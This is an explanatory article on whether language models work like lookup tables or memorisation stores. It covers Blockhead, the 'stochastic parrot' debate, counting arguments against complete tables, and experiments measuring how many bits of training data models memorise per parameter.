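# Lookup-table and memorisation accounts of language models, and how they fare on unfamiliar inputs

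## What the lookup-table account claims

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, and it often answers questions well. The lookup-table account is a family of explanations for this success. Its proponents think that a model has stored a great deal of human writing and answers a prompt by looking up a stored answer or blending a few. Their opponents think that training on text also gives a model general procedures, which it can apply to cases unlike anything in that text.

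Both sides expect much the same behaviour on familiar questions. They disagree about what happens on unfamiliar ones, and about how unfamiliar a question has to be before the stored material stops helping. The disagreement is hard to state more precisely without knowing what a language model does when it answers.

### From context to next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens it has to work with at a given moment are its context. For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next:

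P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For instance, a model might give the highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to", an example from the survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). The surrounding software picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A page of text takes several hundred such rounds.

The model calculates the probabilities in many steps. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector. Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that repeatedly updates each vector by mixing in information from the vectors of other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take up information from the vector for "class". After many layers of these updates, the model computes one score per vocabulary token and rescales the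 scores so that they add up to one.

Parameters are the numbers that govern this mixing and scoring, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. They start out random. Training runs the model on a stretch of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If "be" got a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61; if it got 0.9, the error is 0.11. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words.

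Anything a language model retains from a page of training text is held as small changes to numbers that many other pages have also changed. Training does not copy sentences into the model, and the finished model cannot access the training text unless someone attaches a search tool. People disagree about whether the result still counts as a store.

Developers usually train a model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked before releasing it as a chatbot. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of arguing that a model can only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because its first stage of training rewarded prediction. The training goal shaped the system, but it does not describe everything the system does. A goal that could reward general procedures also does not guarantee that a model has found any.

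### Storing, interpolating, extrapolating

A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input it covers and returns that answer without computing it. A multiplication table on a classroom wall, for example, gives 56 for 7 × 8, but if it stops at 12, it has no entry for 13 × 8.

Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples beyond what the general patterns in the data would supply. If a model can complete a stranger's phone number that appeared on only one web page in its training data, it has memorised the number, because the digits can't be worked out from patterns in English. But a model can continue "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10" without having memorised the sequence, because the next number follows from the pattern.

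Interpolation estimates the answer for a new input from stored answers to inputs around it. If a thermometer showed 10 degrees at noon and 14 at two o'clock, a straight line between the readings gives 12 for one o'clock, which is a sensible guess. Extrapolation estimates answers for inputs outside the range of the stored ones. Extending the same line gives 22 degrees for six o'clock, but the air has usually begun to cool by then.

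Text has no agreed measure of distance, as times of day do. Millière and Buckner therefore define interpolation for language models as prediction in regions that the training data support well, given an appropriate notion of similarity, and extrapolation as prediction where there is little or no support. Similarity depends on what is compared: "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same words but are quite different in who loves whom. Depending on how strict the measure of similarity is, nearly all or almost none of a model's successes can look like interpolation.

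### Four versions of the account

The literal table has one entry for every input the machine could receive. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, now known as Blockhead, which looks up the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges and returns the matching reply. Block used it to criticise the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if its conversation is good enough, because Blockhead would pass by retrieval alone. Few if any people defend the literal table as a description of real systems. Millière and Buckner reject it because models produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A complete table would also be far too large to build.

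A more modest version replaces the complete table with a store of only human-written text, which the machine searches for passages that match the prompt. N-gram models, an older language technology, came close to this. They predict the next token from counts of what followed the same last few tokens, usually five words or fewer, in a body of text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, described LaMDA and GPT-3 in similar terms, writing that they match patterns and draw on massive statistical databases of human language.

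In the compressed version of the lookup table, training squeezes an enormous number of cases into the parameters without keeping them as separate entries, and the model answers a new prompt by interpolating between them. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles to test for skill that memorised answers cannot supply, defended this view in February 2024. He described a language model as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset, which works by memorisation and interpolation. He said such a curve can automate a known task well, as long as the task matches the training data and doesn't require adapting to something new. His remark predates models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Millière and Buckner attribute a similar position to the more sophisticated sceptics, whose main evidence is brittleness. A superficial change in a task's wording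 or structure can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that its earlier success depended on familiarity.

The behavioural claim does not address mechanism. The economist Tom Cunningham set it out in April 2026 in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft. According to the draft, a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains "sufficiently similar tasks". He bases this on two premises: language models have more training data than humans, and they are worse at generalising from it. They should therefore be bad at rare tasks. Cunningham distinguishes a task's rarity from its difficulty, and expects rarity to predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. His example is "chmess", chess with the rules tweaked. A typical person plays chess somewhat better than chmess, but a typical language model should play chess far better than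 chmess, because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

The draft adds that recent models can break some tasks into parts, so they can also do a rare task if its parts are common. Few people have ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but multiplication and capitals are both familiar. Cunningham uses the same idea to explain why models do worse on tasks that take people a long time. Longer tasks are likely to have more subtasks, which makes it more likely that at least one is rare. If 2 per cent of subtasks are rare and they occur independently, the chance that a task contains no rare subtask is about 82 per cent with ten subtasks and about 13 per cent with a hundred.

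That fits the finding he cites from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of an 85 per cent correlation between models' success on software tasks and the time the tasks take people, though he has marked the passage as needing repair. The finding is weak support for the theory, because any fixed chance of error at each step would produce the same decline on longer tasks, whether or not the errors had anything to do with rarity. He also notes that a model which beats another on one benchmark tends to beat it on others, and suggests that the big laboratories all train on roughly the same material. But the same pattern would appear if some models were better all round.

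The theory's weak point is the word "sufficiently". If the only evidence that two tasks are similar enough is that the model succeeded, no result could disprove the theory. The comparison between models and people is less vulnerable to this problem, because a tester can estimate how rare a task is before seeing any scores.

Cunningham calls language models glorified lookup tables, but his precise claim is behavioural and does not require a table. It would also be true of a system that learned real procedures only for tasks that were common in its training data. Finding such a procedure inside a model would therefore count against the idea that the model is a searchable store, but not against the behavioural claim.

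### The "stochastic parrot"

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from a paper mostly about other things, including the biases and documentation of training data. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the output.

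The argument behind this is about meaning, although it sounds like the searchable store. Language pairs forms with meanings, and the training text supplies only the forms. When people read, they also build a picture of what the writer believes and intends, and they do this by habit even when the text has no such writer. On this view, readers supply the coherence they find in a model's output. Bender and colleagues knew that transformers take in far longer stretches of text than n-gram models and stay on topic over paragraphs. They also expected high scores on tests of understanding, and asked what anyone would learn from a model that could manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through" them. The paper discusses storage separately, as a privacy risk, because someone can prompt a model to reproduce personal details from its training data. Larger models are more vulnerable to this.

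In a 2026 interview, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, the linguist Emily Bender still maintained that language models only manipulate form and imitate the way people use language. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, add that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent, a claim that no test score could count against. Test scores do bear on another of Bender's claims. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this implies that models do no better than guessing, but they plainly do better on many kinds of question. She may have meant only that nothing in the system aims at truth,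 which is compatible with any level of accuracy.

Other people use the phrase for other claims. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (March 2026), the researcher David Manheim counts seven. Four have little to do with storage: that models have no goals of their own, that they cannot really revise their beliefs, that nobody can hold them accountable for what they assert, and that they lack some ingredient of mind that no computation could provide. The other three matter here: that models are Markov chains over tokens, that their competence is brittle pattern-matching that will collapse on unfamiliar material, and that their internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning. Manheim considers the Markov claim untenable and the other two weak. He complains that critics who lose the argument over one meaning can move to another without admitting it.

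He judges the Markov claim too quickly. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. A model with fixed parameters and a limited context fits that definition if the entire context counts as the state, but this doesn't show how the model arrives at its probabilities. The evidence rules out a narrower account, in which the model is a table of how often one short run of tokens followed another in the training text. A commenter on the post also doubts that the 2021 paper ever made the Markov claim, and reads it as saying only that a model, before any further training, predicts tokens from their context. The commenter quotes one of the paper's authors as saying that models are not designed for verbatim playback and instead "parrot smaller spans of text" that make a probable continuation.

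Margaret Mitchell, another of the authors, now distinguishes language models from the AI systems that developers build around them, and by Manheim's account does not count the systems as parrots. The writer Eryk Salvaggio's *on flocks* makes a similar exception for agentic systems, in which models carry out tasks in several steps using other software. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the phrase also dates from a time when further training was at an early stage. A person who says "parrot" today may therefore mean a model trained only to predict web text, a finished chatbot or an agent, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

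Marcus also likes the phrase but gives it yet another meaning. According to Manheim's summary, Marcus grants that models have rich internal representations but thinks they are the wrong kind. He argues that reasoning needs symbols: variables that can stand for anything, and rules that apply whatever the variables stand for. In his view, a system without them relies on shallow correlations and fails when the material changes. He therefore expects many of the same failures as Cunningham, but attributes them to the lack of symbols and rules rather than, as Cunningham does, to a lack of examples. If he is right, adding examples of a rare task should improve performance on that task without fixing the general weakness.

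### Five kinds of unfamiliar input

"Unfamiliar" covers several different situations, and the versions of the account do not treat them alike.

The mildest kind of unfamiliar input is a new string, such as a request for a birthday poem for a neighbour's tortoise. Perhaps nobody has typed those exact words before, but birthday poems are common. A new combination joins known parts in a way that the training data did not, as in the question about 132, 832 and Bolivia. That question only needs its parts placed side by side, but the meaning of "Paul loves Jerry" depends on which name fills which role. A system has to work that out if its training data included "Jerry loves Paul" but not the reverse.

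A longer or harder case extends a familiar task beyond the examples, say from adding ten-digit numbers to adding forty-digit ones. A task with a changed rule looks familiar but differs in what counts as correct, as chmess does. The last kind is a problem that nobody had solved when the training text was written, such as an open question in mathematics. The training data cannot contain the answer to such a problem, unless someone had published it unnoticed.

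The table lists what each version predicts. Block stipulated that Blockhead's database is complete, so Blockhead yields no predictions. The column for the literal table therefore assumes that its entries come from the training text. The predictions about combinations, long tasks and changed rules come from Cunningham's draft, and the rest follow from the definitions above.

| Unfamiliar input | Literal table | Searchable store | Compressed table | Behavioural claim |
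|---|---|---|---|---|
| New string | Fails: no entry | Succeeds if a close match exists | Succeeds | Succeeds if the task is common |
| New combination of known parts | Fails | Succeeds only if the parts can stand side by side | Succeeds near combinations found in training | Succeeds if the task splits into common tasks |
| Longer or harder case | Fails | Fails beyond the stored cases | Gets worse with distance from the stored cases | Gets worse as rare subtasks accumulate |
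| Changed rule | Fails | Gives the answer under the old rule | Drifts towards the old answer | Does far worse than under the old rule, and loses more than people do |
| Problem nobody had solved | Fails | Fails unless the solution lay unnoticed in the store | Fails unless the solution lies between known ones | Fails unless the solution splits into common steps |

The last two columns are similar in every row, so test scores alone will rarely distinguish the compressed table from the behavioural claim. To do that, researchers have to look inside the model or control its training data.

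Not every failure in the table is evidence of storage. A pocket calculator follows a real procedure for addition, but it would get most sums wrong if the user meant the digits in base eight. A person who knows how to multiply will still make mistakes with forty-digit numbers and no paper. Millière and Buckner explain this by distinguishing performance from competence, since a system can fail or succeed at a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, it can succeed because the test questions were in its training data. A drop in a model's score on a changed task is stronger evidence of storage when people have taken both versions of the test and their scores dropped less.

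Successes also need careful interpretation, especially in the bottom row. Almost any solution, once found, can be split into steps that each look ordinary, so a defender of the behavioural claim could always say afterwards that the steps were common. The claim can be refuted there only if its defenders say beforehand what counts as a common step and how much of the work lies in choosing and ordering the steps.

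## Why no table can hold an entry for every text

Arithmetic is enough to refute the literal table, because the number of possible prompts grows too fast with length for any physical object to store an entry for each. As premises and a conclusion, the counting argument runs as follows:

1. A lookup table has a separate entry for each input it answers.
2. The system in question gives good answers to most texts up to some length.
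3. There are far more such texts than any physical object could store entries for.
4. The system is a physical object.
5. So the system does not answer by looking up a separate entry for each text.

The first premise is a definition, and nobody disputes that computers are physical. The other premises require an estimate of the number of texts, which anyone can make, and tests to establish the range of the system's good answers.

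### How many texts there are

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a modest size for a language model. The number of different strings of 20 tokens is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so if every atom could store one entry, there would be room for about one in 10^14 of these strings. Each further token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000, and at 1,000 tokens there are about 10^4699.

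Most of these strings are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. The count that matters is the number of plausible texts, which information theory offers a way to estimate. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, put the information in English at about one bit per character. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If people typed letters and spaces at random, each character would carry nearly five bits, but spelling, grammar and sense make most characters easy to guess from what came before. At one bit per character, there are about 2^n likely texts of n characters. For 500 characters, a short paragraph, that gives

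2^500 ≈ 3 × 10^150

The count passes the number of atoms at 266 characters, or about three lines of print.

A complete table would still be infeasible even if the estimate were off by a good deal. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber chose one bit per character as a cautious figure, since Brown and colleagues had published an upper bound of 1.75 bits in 1992. At 1.75 bits, 500 characters allow about 10^263 texts. At half a bit, 1,000 characters still allow about 10^150.

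Shieber also worked out how long a conversation a table could cover if it filled the entire universe. He allowed one bit of storage in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, and charged only one bit for each stored conversation. If the store holds C bits and speech carries β bits per second, the longest conversation the table can cover lasts

t = log₂(C) / β

At 200 words a minute and five characters a word, speech carries 16.7 bits per second. The universe would hold around 5 × 10^183 bits, which makes t about 37 seconds. Because t grows only with the logarithm of the storage space, a universe ten times as old, and so ten times as wide, would add just 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store cuts the limit to 27 seconds. A more realistic store, a ball one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

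Letting similar texts share an entry would shrink the table. For example, two questions that differ only by a typing mistake should get the same answer. But the machine then has to work out which texts belong together before it can look anything up, which a plain lookup table doesn't do. The machine depends more on computation as the sharing saves more space.

Nobody can try 10^150 texts, so evidence about the system's range has to come from samples. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch very probably covers more than half the board. Likewise, a system that answers most of a random sample of questions can very probably answer most questions of that kind. A table that covered half of all inputs would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing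 all 20 inputs in a random sample, and any table that could exist covers far less than half.

However, real prompts repeat more often than a random sample would, so a small table of popular questions could satisfy many users while lacking an entry for nearly everything else they might have asked. The argument is convincing only when testers choose inputs that nobody could have listed in advance.

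### Block's table and Levesque's room

Shieber traces the idea of the complete table to a 1956 remark by Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy, who complained that a machine with a suitable dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense. Block developed this into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

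Blockhead's programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are sensible. They might base those remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness came from the programmers.

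Block knew how large the table would be. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, or about five bits a word, the same as Shieber's figure. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of these sentences make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He says his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

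Block also suggests ways to save space, such as limiting the conversation to a vocabulary of 850 words, or storing conversations as a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say. Because only the judge's remarks multiply the entries in a tree, the same store could cover conversations about twice as long if both sides talk equally. He concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion.

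The counting argument is compatible with Block's, because a machine can be conceivable but impossible to build. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and changes the definition of intelligence to exclude it. Under his definition, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He claims only to have answered Block's objection, and leaves open whether another objection to the Turing test succeeds.

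In 2009 the computer scientist Hector Levesque used the size of the table to argue against the philosopher John Searle in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese replies by following a book of instructions. He concluded that the right behaviour does not amount to understanding, and said the same would hold if the man memorised the book. Levesque replied that this depends on what is in the book, and replaced Chinese with something easier to analyse.

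Levesque imagines a man who cannot add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers, at which point the man finds the sum. Someone who memorised Book A could give correct sums without knowing how to add, but the book would need 10^200 entries. Levesque assumes the universe has 10^100 atoms, far more than the usual estimate, and each atom would still have to hold 10^100 entries. A partial book with 10^20 entries would have only a one in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

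Book B is more like a pamphlet, with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it. The man starts with the right-hand column and uses the table to add its twenty digits one by one to a running total. He writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column and repeats the process. Each addition to the running total takes three lookups, so the whole sum takes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. Levesque claims that a man who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition.

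Both books contain tables, but Book B uses the same hundred entries for every column of every list. Levesque also considers a Book C, whose table holds the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. He counts using this book as addition too, because the man still has to work through the list and combine the results. So a system can use lookups without the whole system being a lookup table.

Levesque concludes that nobody could get such sums right without adding, and that faking an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is even less plausible. These conclusions are less secure than his arithmetic. He counts as addition any procedure that takes the numbers apart and works for every list, which settles part of the question by definition. For Chinese, he admits that nobody yet knows what the book would have to contain. His argument also assumes that every answer is correct, so it does not show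 how a language model works if it gets only some long sums right.

### Representing a rule and learning it

A table small enough to store may still be too large to fill in. In 1963 Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar objection to word-sequence models as accounts of how people know a language. These models have a separate parameter for the probability of each word after each sequence of preceding words, and Miller and Chomsky argued that a child could not learn so many values.

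Suppose each of the 10^30 sentences in Miller's count of 20-word sentences needed its own parameter for what comes next. A ten-year childhood lasts about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so a child would have to learn more than 10^21 parameters every second. A model that looks back only three words has far fewer parameters, but it cannot use "dogs" to predict "bark" rather than "barks" after "The dogs that the man next door keeps in his yard".

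The objection to a word-sequence table's size holds because its entries are learned separately. A page of training text affects only the entries for the exact sequences it contains, so trillions of words would leave almost all of the 10^30 entries blank. Language models can be trained despite having hundreds of billions of parameters because any page of training text can improve the same ones.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) distinguishes what a model can represent from what it can learn. If a model cannot represent a task, no setting of its parameters would make it succeed. If it can represent the task but not learn it, a setting that works exists, but training cannot find it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy also classifies claims that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it would take too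 long, and that producing it is not a computational process.

His example of a failure to represent is that an n-gram model of fixed length cannot add two arbitrary integers. If each digit and symbol is a token, a model that predicts from the last four tokens uses only "111=" after both "12345+11111=" and "22345+11111=". It must therefore give the same probabilities for the next digit in both cases, although the first answer begins with 2 and the second with 3. More training data cannot help, because the digits the model needs are outside its four-token context. A model with a longer fixed context has the same problem with longer numbers.

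Taken literally, the example also applies to a transformer with a fixed context, which cannot add numbers too long to fit into it. And an n-gram model with a long enough context could add two ten-digit numbers if someone filled in at least 10^20 entries. It is fairer to compare two models whose contexts can both hold the whole sum. The n-gram model then needs an entry for every pair of numbers, so the counting argument applies to it. A transformer can share parameters between sums, which makes a procedure like the one in Book B possible, though training may not find one.

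Guerzhoy reads "stochastic parrot" as a comparison of language models with n-gram models, and classes it as a claim about what the models can represent. He thinks surprisingly many sceptical arguments are instead about what they can learn. Mathematical results suggest that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is usually whether they can learn those mechanisms from data.

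A failed prediction shows how easily people confuse claims about learning with claims about representation. In 2020 Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller examined how GPT-2, an early language model, completed "Three plus five equals". They argued that the task was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, later succeeded at such sums. Guerzhoy classes the prediction as a claim about learning, but suspects that it rested on an assumption about representation. GPT-2's answers looked as if the model chose digits arbitrarily, much as an n-gram model might.

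Nobody has proved that language models cannot learn human-level language. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a purported proof about a general class of systems that includes language models. According to Guerzhoy, it shows only that such systems cannot learn some functions, under standard assumptions about computation, and does not show that producing human-level language is one of them. He also says they implicitly assume that language models, like n-gram models, need an exponential amount of data.

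### What the counting argument leaves open

Any language model with a finite context matches some lookup table exactly. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the context holds at most L of them, the number of possible contexts is

V + V² + … + V^L

The number of possible contexts is finite. If its parameters are fixed and its arithmetic is done the same way each time, the model computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context. Someone with unlimited paper could therefore list every context with its probabilities. The random choice of a token happens after the probabilities are computed, so it does not affect the list.

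The list describes the model's function, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, but leaves out the mechanism that gets from one to the other. The counting argument concerns only the mechanism. A language model is equivalent to a table, but this tells us very little, because the same is true of a pocket calculator. Block extends the point to people, who would also be tables if being equivalent to a table made something a table. He argues that finely enough rounded sensory input would have the same effects on a person as the original, so only finitely many streams of input are possible in a given time, and programmers could in principle list them all, together with suitable responses.

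A lookup table covering every context of up to 1,000 tokens would have about 10^4699 rows. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters produces the probabilities for all of them, so different rows must depend on the same parameters. We cannot tell from these sizes whether the parameters encode general rules, a way of blending remembered examples, or a mixture of both.

It also does not show that the model understands anything. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by searching for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father, because "father" ranked above "everybody" on its list. ELIZA could respond to endless sentences that nobody had stored, so it was not a table of all possible inputs. Block still considers it totally without intelligence. He thinks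 intelligence requires "richness" of processing, but admits he cannot say much about what this richness is.

ELIZA also shows how a small store can handle unlimited inputs, since it used rules to choose among a few stored phrases. Block suggests that a machine with a fairly small number of conversation trees and a bag of such tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes such machines from the thought experiment, which requires an exhaustive table. However, a store combined with rules is a far more plausible account of language models than an exhaustive table.

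The searchable store is a system of this kind. It holds only existing text and continues from the closest match. Levesque's objection to partial books does not apply to it, because his partial book gives no answer when an entry is missing, while the store always produces a word, though it may be a bad one.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis, an assumption to keep until evidence overturns it. They worry that a model may retrieve its answers from the training data, like a student who finds an exam's answer key online and copies it out. A system can do that without an entry for every possible question. To measure how much of a model's success comes from retrieval, researchers need to know how much of its training text it has kept, and how well it does when nothing it has kept fits the question.

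## How much a model can store

A searchable store needs to hold only text that people have already written, and whether a model has room for that text depends on how much information its parameters can hold. Some people cite parameter counts to argue that models are too small to have stored their training data, while others argue from the same counts that models are so large that storage explains everything they do.

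### Two arguments from parameter counts

A commenter in an online forum argued that a language model is too small to predict text by brute force, because it would have to store the context in front of every token in its training data. For a trillion training tokens, the commenter multiplied the number of tokens by the length of the context and the bytes per token, which gave 8,192 terabytes. The model's parameters, at most 65 billion of them at four bytes each, take up no more than 260 gigabytes. The commenter concluded that training forces a model to find compact general solutions, such as one procedure that covers every request for a program that prints a given phrase.

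This comparison exaggerates the gap. Neighbouring contexts overlap almost completely, so storing the text once stores them all. At two bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 2 terabytes, about eight times the parameters' 260 gigabytes rather than 30,000 times. But 260 gigabytes also overstates how much the model can store, because it assumes that training can use every bit of every parameter.

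The opposite argument starts from how flexible large models are. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can pass through every point and still be useless between them. A model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers might therefore succeed because it has fitted so much text that little is left to predict. Another forum commenter suggested that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got much and perhaps almost all of its ability from holding nearly the entire internet in memory.

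### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment on image recognition shows the problem with using a model's size to infer how much it has stored. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". The pictures no longer predicted their labels, so a network could get the training labels right only by storing them.

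The networks easily learned the random labels. One of them, a small version of a design called Inception, got all the training labels right but scored 9.78 per cent on new pictures, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels. Training took only a little longer than with the true labels.

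With the true labels and the same settings, the small Inception network also got every training picture right, but scored 85.75 per cent on new ones. It had 1.6 million parameters, or 33 for each of the 50,000 training pictures. In slides for a 2017 talk on the work, Zhang and colleagues list networks with 24 to 179 parameters per training picture.

So a network can have ample room to memorise its training data and still generalise, and it may do both at once. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions. They still fitted every label, and their errors on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels.

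The result also ruled out a standard explanation of why networks generalise, which was that they can express only fairly simple patterns. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network with that limit could not have fitted random labels. Regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated solutions during training, helped networks generalise a little but was not the main cause. The small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on new pictures with two such techniques and 85.75 per cent without them.

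### Measuring memorisation in bits

Experiments with random labels show that networks can memorise, but not how much, and a label is much shorter than a page of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models can store. They separate what a model retains from its training data into generalisation and unintended memorisation. Generalisation is information about how such data arise in general, such as the rules of English spelling, and unintended memorisation is everything else.

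One measure of how much a model has memorised uses compression. If a model gives a token the probability p, an encoder with access to the model can write that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that has memorised a passage gives the passage's tokens high probabilities, so the encoder needs few bits to write it.

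A passage can also be cheap because it is predictable. To allow for this, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general patterns. The unintended memorisation of a passage x is

H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x that someone could write with the help of whatever follows the bar. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so they estimate both terms from the models' probabilities. For the second term, they use whichever model gives the passage the higher probability. If a passage costs 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If it costs 110 bits with the trained model, the memorisation is zero.

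The paper's example is the question "What is 2^100?", whose answer has 31 digits. A model that gets it right may have stored the digits from its training data or may have worked them out. If the reference model can do the arithmetic, the answer already takes few bits to encode, so it does not count as memorised under the measure.

"How much do language models memorize?" (Morris et al., 2025) measured the most a model can store by training small transformers, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings. The strings had no patterns to generalise from, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704.

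The models memorised small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the total they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Training does not always find the best parameter values, so the true limit could be higher. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

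### When the text no longer fits

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from web pages, after removing duplicates. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions of new text got worse, but they improved rapidly once the amount passed capacity. Unintended memorisation, measured against a stronger reference model, rose and then fell as the amount of text increased.

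They suggest that a model which can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and so learns patterns that many passages have in common. They call the change "grokking", although the word usually refers to a jump in accuracy late in training on a fixed set of examples. The finding supports the forum commenter's idea that limited space encourages general solutions.

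A model with enough room to memorise its training data may still learn a rule instead, if the rule is quicker to learn. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on a form of division in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some of these models had more than enough estimated capacity to store every training answer, but they learned to answer unseen questions without first memorising the training set. Song and Ye attribute this to speed, since models of that size learned the rule faster than they could store an equal amount of random information.

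Models trained on more text than they can store still memorise some passages, mostly those with rare words. Morris and colleagues trained such a model, with 20 million parameters, on English web text and ranked the passages by how much of each it had memorised. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which had been included in the English collection by accident. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

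Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a model's error on a passage whether the passage had been in its training data. The formula they fitted to the results implies that, for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, this method would do no better than guessing on the average passage. They checked the formula on two larger models, the bigger of which had 1.5 billion parameters. It was accurate where it predicted very good or very poor detection, but it overestimated detection in between, predicting a score of 0.75 where the measured scores were 0.71 and 0.66.

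### Why the estimates differ

Other experiments have found fewer bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program picked each person's birthday, university, employer and other facts at random. A birthday was one of 67,200 possible dates and so carried about 16 bits, and all the facts about one person came to about 48 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varying sentences, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's facts took up about 24 parameters.

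After some further training, the models could answer questions about the facts, such as when a person was born, so they had not simply stored the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They extrapolate from invented biographies and assume that the model sees every fact often enough.

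Song and Ye obtained an even lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, when they trained transformers to give random labels to random strings.

| Experiment | What the model stored | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
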